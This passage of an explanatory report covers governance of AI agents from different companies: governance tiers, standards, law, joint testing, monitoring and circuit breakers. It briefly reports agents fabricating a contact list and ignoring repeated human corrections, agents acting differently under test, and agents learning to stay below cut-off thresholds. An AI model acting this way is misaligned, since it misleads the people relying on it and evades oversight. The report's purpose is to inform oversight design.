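Platforms can also use identification to block competitors' agents. Amazon launched its own agentic products in 2025, so it has a commercial reason to keep out other companies' shopping agents, whatever the merits of its security concerns, and agents that identify themselves are easier to keep out. As long as honest identification mainly leads to being blocked, providers have a reason to make their agents look like ordinary customers, and websites lose the information they need to tell careful agents from careless ones.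 A site could reduce that incentive by offering identified agents benefits such as a reliable interface or a higher request limit, and by blocking agents for what they do rather than who made them.

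## Who sets and enforces the rules between providers

An operator can refuse requests from another company's assistant, but it can't make that company test the assistant, hand over its logs or undo an update. How much one company can demand of another's agent depends on the rules they share. Reid and colleagues sort agent systems into three tiers by the minimum governance that binds any two interacting agents.

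### The three governance tiers

Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent. Under federated governance, several organisations bring their agents into a shared environment with common rules, which they either negotiate or accept from a platform. In an open environment, there is no common authority, and companies follow shared standards only if they choose to.

| | Singular governance | Federated governance | Open environment |
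|---|---|---|---|
| Who can require testing | The organisation | The agreement or platform, as a condition of joining | Nobody; each company tests its own agents |
| Who can see the whole system | The organisation | The platform, if members have to share data | Nobody |
| Who can stop an agent | The organisation | The agent's owner, or the platform within the shared environment | The agent's owner; others can only refuse to deal with it |
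| Who settles a dispute | The organisation's managers | An arbitrator or procedure named in the agreement | A court, if the parties can identify each other |

People with full authority over agents can still fail to control them. Reid and colleagues describe a public experiment in which several agents shared a file system. One agent invented a contact list and asked another to use it. The second agent created an empty file whose name implied it held 93 contacts, and the rest took the file as evidence that the list had once existed. All the agents tried to recover the list, even though people repeatedly told them it had never existed.

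Federated rules often work at human speed. In an invented example, a company authorises its purchasing agent to spend $20,000 on servers. During a negotiation lasting several days, the company notices that it meant $10,000 and corrects the limit. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. The company can't cancel the deal alone and has to use the marketplace's dispute process. A cooling-off period, or a rule that both agents confirm the terms with their principals before closing, would have given the company time to step in.

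In an open environment, a company has two main options. It can restrict its agent to a few harmless actions and treat every other agent as a possible attacker. Or it can let the agent do more, but only with agents that have adopted the same voluntary standards and can prove it. The second option needs registries and reputation systems that many companies trust, and these are still immature.

A company can also change tiers without noticing. If a clinic builds a booking service for human patients and the patients start sending AI assistants to book for them, the clinic's system now includes agents it doesn't govern.

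### The video consultation crosses all three tiers

| Link | Tier | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| B's call-quality agent and energy agent | Singular | B governs both, even if it bought them from different makers |
| A's assistant and company D's scheduling agent | Federated | A contract between A and D can set the rules |
| A's assistant and the clinic's booking agent | Federated or open | It depends on whether the assistant logs in under terms that its provider will honour |
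| A's assistant and B's call-quality agent | Open | A and B have no agreement |

Company C runs the assistant's language model in its cloud. Reid and colleagues would treat A and C as jointly running one agent, so their cloud contract would govern the link between them.

When the picture breaks up at 3:08, these differences limit what anyone can find out. B can replay its own agents' decisions on a digital twin. A can demand D's log if their contract allows it. Neither A nor B can demand the other's log, and the patient, who is a customer of both, can't make them run a joint test.

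B could bring A's requests under federated rules by publishing terms for its steady-video service. The terms might require test calls, a minimum period for keeping logs, and arbitration. But they would cover only assistants that ask for the service. An assistant that just lowers the picture resolution, causing B's energy agent to switch off equipment, would never have to accept them.

### What the standards bodies have produced

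Several bodies are working on rules for interacting agents, but their documents differ in status. A draft may change or be abandoned. A voluntary standard is finished, but a company has to follow it only if a contract or law requires it. A binding rule applies whether or not a company agrees.

| Body | Work on interacting agents | Status |
|---|---|---|
| IETF, for internet protocols | Proposed design for a network management agent, and the response by Janz and colleagues | Drafts that expire after six months |
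| ETSI's group on network automation | Specifications for coordinating control loops, and a study of where agents belong | Voluntary specifications; the study is informative |
| 3GPP, for mobile networks | Coordination of automatic radio functions that change the same settings | Voluntary specifications that operators commonly require from suppliers |
| TM Forum | A2A-T, the telecom extensions to A2A | Voluntary and still in development, with published code |
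| GSMA and ITU | Plan to cooperate on open telecom AI | Non-binding letter of intent |
| NIST, the US standards institute | AI Risk Management Framework (2023) and an initiative on agent standards (2026) | Voluntary guidance; the agent work is at an early stage |

ETSI, a European standards organisation, has the most developed treatment of conflicts between agents, according to Janz and colleagues. One of its specifications lets an operator give each control loop a priority, switch its actions on or off, and decide the order when two loops try to change the same thing. 3GPP has had standards for coordinating automatic radio functions since Release 10, well before language-model agents existed. Both sets of standards are most useful within a single operator's network.

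The work on agents from different companies is less mature. In June 2026, the working group hadn't adopted the IETF design, whose file name still had an author's name where an adopted draft has "ietf". The response by Janz and colleagues expires on December 12, 2026, unless they renew it.

The newest item in the table, the letter of intent between the GSMA and the ITU (the United Nations agency for telecommunications), is also the least concrete, with no funding or timeline yet. *GSMA and ITU sign letter of intent on telecom AI* (de Looper, 2026) reports that the two organisations built the letter around an existing programme called Open Telco AI.

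None of these documents gives its authors the power to inspect or stop an agent. B can require its equipment maker to follow a standard by writing it into a purchase contract, but B has no such contract with A.

### Inside the network's domain or beside it

Standards authors also disagree about where a network agent belongs. Networks consist of management domains, such as B's radio network, each with its own authority. A domain keeps the official record of its state, assigns resources to requests and enforces its own policies. An agent could work inside a domain as one of its services, or beside it as a peer that changes the same equipment independently.

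Suppose B's call-quality agent tries to raise the transmit power above a cap in the domain's policy. If the agent operates as a peer, it may send the change itself while the domain's own software restores the old value. If it operates inside the domain, it submits a proposal to the process that handles every other change, which can reject the proposal before the power changes.

Janz and colleagues say the IETF design implicitly treats the agent as a peer, which they consider the hardest arrangement to coordinate. They recommend placing the agent inside the domain by default. Most of the conflicts described in the IETF design would then be internal to the domain, where existing ETSI methods can handle them. ETSI's study also places the agent inside the domain, so the IETF and ETSI standards would be compatible.

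The case for running agents as services inside a domain is strong when one operator owns everything involved. However, whoever supplies the domain's management software may then control which agents can join, and an independent supplier might find it easier to sell an agent that operates as a peer. This approach also doesn't work between companies, because company A's assistant will never be a service inside company B's network. B still needs a way to deal with agents outside its domain. Janz and colleagues accept that separate domains will have to negotiate or use markets.

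### What the law covers

An open environment has no common authority over agents, but the companies behind them still have to obey the law. Most of the relevant law is about companies and products, and it only partly covers interactions between agents.

The EU AI Act is binding, but most of its duties concern a single system or model. Under the Act, AI is high-risk if it is a safety component in the operation of critical digital infrastructure. B's energy agent probably falls outside that category, since its job is to save electricity. In 2026, EU lawmakers moved to postpone the duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models already have to assess systemic risks and report serious incidents, and the European Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. The Act's preamble mentions chain reactions as one of these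 systemic risks. The developers' duties may cover the model behind A's assistant, but nobody is required to assess how the assistant and B's older automation behave together.

One of the Act's duties does apply to interactions. Since August 2026, providers have had to design AI systems that deal directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless it's obvious. If A's assistant phones the clinic's receptionist, it has to make clear that it is an AI, but the rule doesn't require it to identify itself to B's agent.

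EU competition law prohibits competitors from coordinating through agreements or concerted practices, even when they use software to do it. But a company can legally adapt to its rivals' prices independently, so high prices that pricing agents reach without communicating may be legal.

Competition law is easier to apply when competitors share software. In the *Eturas* case, the operator of an online booking system sent Lithuanian travel agencies a message saying the system would cap their discounts at 3%. The EU's highest court ruled in 2016 that if an agency knew of the message and did not distance itself from the scheme, courts may presume it took part. A California law in force since January 2026 bans using shared pricing algorithms as part of an agreement to restrain trade. It also bans coercing others into adopting the prices these algorithms recommend.

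Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which two electronic agents can form a contract even if no person reviewed what they did. So if a provider's agent replies "Steady video confirmed until 3:20," the provider can't disown the promise merely because no employee saw it. The provider could still state in its terms that its agent's replies are not promises.

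The Singapore case *Quoine v B2C2* was a dispute over trades made by software. In 2017, the trading program that supplied most of the prices on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange stopped working. With few offers left, the exchange's software closed some customers' positions at whatever price it could find. A program owned by the trading firm B2C2 traded with them at its fallback price, about 250 times the market rate. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day. In 2020, Singapore's Court of Appeal held that Quoine had broken its contract with B2C2. To decide whether B2C2 had knowingly exploited a mistake, the judges looked at what its programmer knew, since the program only followed his instructions. That test will be harder to apply to a language-model agent, because no programmer chooses the particular offers it makes.

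**Liability.** A patient who is harmed may have a claim even without a contract. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. Courts deciding whether a product is defective must consider how other products used with it, including connected ones, could foreseeably affect it. This gives A a reason to test its assistant with networks that save power. The directive covers injury, property damage and lost data, but not lost time. B's mobile service is not itself a product, so complaints about it will mostly depend on the patient's contract.

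**Network neutrality** rules matter if B's agent favours some providers' assistants over others. EU law requires internet providers to treat all traffic equally, whoever sends it. B may manage traffic for technical reasons, such as giving all live video less delay than downloads, but not for commercial ones. So on ordinary internet access, B can't sell A better treatment than a rival's assistant gets.

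B could offer steady video as a separate specialised service if the call needs a quality that ordinary access can't provide. B must then have enough capacity to keep the service from harming everyone else's internet access. This is hardest on a crowded cell, which is where capacity would be worth auctioning, so some of the priority markets that researchers have simulated might be illegal in the EU. The European Commission's January 2026 proposal for a Digital Networks Act would keep the principle of equal treatment and help clarify how it applies to new services. In the United States, a federal appeals court struck down the national net neutrality rules in January 2025, but California and some other states have their own.

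A learning agent could also discriminate without being told to. If A's video software happens to adapt in ways that save B energy, B's agent may learn to give A's calls better conditions. B's written policy would still look neutral, so a regulator would have to compare the conditions that different providers get to detect the discrimination.

### Joint testing

In a joint test, companies run their agents together in a shared environment that records what happens. If no such environment exists, one company can build a stand-in for another's agent, but the test is then only as realistic as the first company's guesses about the second.

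Joint testing is expensive because detecting rare failures takes many calls. If 3,000 test calls pass without a failure, the testers can be about 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. Testing every pairing of 12 assistants with four operators to that standard would take 144,000 calls. When one company updates its assistant, retesting its four pairings would take another 12,000. Simulated calls are cheaper than real ones, but they still require running the language models.

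Passing a test is also limited evidence of how an agent will behave in use. Reid and colleagues point out that an agent may behave differently when tested, and that a result can go out of date even if the agent doesn't change. For example, a booking agent might pass when tested with a handful of other agents, then compete with dozens for the same slots six months later.

The companies would have to agree on who pays. Fees based on traffic would probably be fairer to small providers than equal fees. But a company that stays out still benefits when others fix their agents, which makes voluntary funding unreliable. Reid and colleagues suggest that a standards body with government funding may be best placed to organise shared identity systems, and the same could be true of test environments.

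Tests also reveal how an agent behaves, which its provider may not want competitors to know. A neutral laboratory could give each provider the full test record for its own agent and tell the others only which combinations failed and under what conditions.

### Incident sharing, monitoring and cut-offs

Public databases of AI incidents mostly contain harms that have made the news. Companies discover subtler failures internally and often keep them quiet to protect their reputations. An agreement between companies can require them to report such failures to one another. The reports needn't contain customer data. In a 2025 trial by Swift, the bank messaging network, 13 banks improved their fraud detection by sharing patterns instead of customer records.

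Population-wide monitoring means looking for patterns that no company could find in its own logs, such as many sellers raising prices together or thousands of assistants switching suppliers in the same minute. Under federated governance, a platform can do this if its members have to supply the data, but in an open environment no one can collect it.

Monitoring prices requires access to competitors' current prices and bids. Sharing that data among the competitors might help them collude and could itself break competition law, so the monitor would have to keep the raw data confidential and publish only delayed or combined figures.

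The monitor may also have interests of its own. Janz and colleagues cite research on markets where agents persist and learn, and where even the market's operator starts to act strategically. In that analysis, monitoring did not discourage cheating, but structural changes removed the incentive for it. These changes included binding commitments, competition between operators, and separating the operator from those who benefit.

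Circuit breakers are automatic cut-offs that act when monitoring detects trouble. Stock exchanges use them to pause trading. For agents, Reid and colleagues suggest a series of steps, from limiting the rate of requests to pausing the whole system. They advise keeping the thresholds secret so that agents can't learn to stay just below them.

A pause is safe only if the system has a safe state to return to. If B's energy agent stops while a frequency band is off, the band stays off and the crowding continues. B would also need to restore a fixed configuration when the agent stops.

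Stopping a failure that has spread across several companies' platforms is even harder. The operators have no forum for coordinating a halt, and it's unclear what legal protection a company would have if its halt interrupted other people's business.

### Whom experts hold responsible

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts on 24 types of AI risk, held in three rounds from September to November 2025. The survey used the Delphi method, in which participants see one another's anonymous ratings and reasons and can then revise their own. One of the 24 types was multi-agent risk, which includes conflict, collusion, cascading failures and new security weaknesses, and 109 participants said they had expertise in it.

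On average, the experts gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030, even if companies and governments took pragmatic precautions. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. Multi-agent risk was not among the five they rated most severe. These probabilities may well be too high. The participants were AI risk specialists, some of whom had put themselves forward, and earlier research found that specialists often assign much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than skilled forecasters do.

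For most risks, the experts assigned the greatest responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. They assigned less to infrastructure providers, meaning companies that supply computing power, cloud services or data. For multi-agent risks, the experts disagreed about these providers' role. One expert considered them highly responsible because many agents work through web calls to MCP servers, so the companies that carry those calls could require authentication. Saeri and colleagues think more data won't settle the disagreement, because it depends on how much blame a distant cause deserves.

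The survey's categories only partly fit the video consultation. C is an infrastructure provider because it runs the assistant's model in its cloud, but it would also count as a developer of general-purpose AI if it built the model. B runs its own agents and carries everyone else's traffic, but the definition doesn't mention mobile networks, so B's category is unclear.

Another expert worried that people will come to depend so heavily on millions of interacting agents that they won't be able to switch them off to find a fault. If that is right, companies should agree on how to cut agents off before the agents become essential.

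### Gatekeepers and open access

A central gatekeeper, such as a large platform that decides which agents may enter, can require tests, monitor all the agents, suspend an agent and settle disputes. An open environment has no one in that role. The gatekeeper can also use these powers against competitors, as Perplexity accused Amazon of doing.

Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), one of whom works for the AI company Imbue, argue in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* that platforms have too much freedom to refuse agents. They describe an arms race in which platforms block agents, often secretly, and developers find ways around the blocks. They think the relevant US law was developed to control scrapers, which copy web pages in bulk, and doesn't suit an agent that does what its user could do in person.

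Older cases limit when a platform can use trespass law to keep agents out. In 2000, a court stopped a company whose crawler made up about 1.5% of eBay's daily traffic, treating the crawling as a kind of trespass. Three years later, California's highest court rejected a similar claim by Intel over mass emails because they had neither damaged nor impaired its servers. Under the Intel ruling, a platform has to show damage or impairment, but it can still ban agents in its terms of service and sue for breach of contract.

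Pattison and colleagues propose three principles:

- Delegation: people who are entitled to use a service should normally be able to use it through an agent they have authorised.
- Transparency: agents should disclose their purpose and whom they act for, and platforms should disclose how they treat agents.
- Proportional restriction: platforms should restrict agents only to prevent concrete harm, and by the least restrictive means.

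These principles support open access to the clinic's booking site. The patient may book an appointment there, so the patient's assistant should be allowed to as well. If assistants overload the site, the clinic should try limiting how often each one can send requests before it considers banning them.

Acting for the patient gives A's assistant a much weaker claim on B's network. An agent exercises rights its user already has, and the patient has no right to change a radio cell's settings or move ahead of other customers. B therefore has good reason to admit only tested agents to a service that changes how the cell runs. B would find it much harder to justify refusing the assistant ordinary internet access.

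A company with good reason to control which agents enter its network still needs limits on that power. It could publish its entry tests, apply them to its own agents, and give reasons when it refuses an agent. If it also sells a phone assistant, someone else should run the tests, because the company would profit whenever a rival assistant failed.
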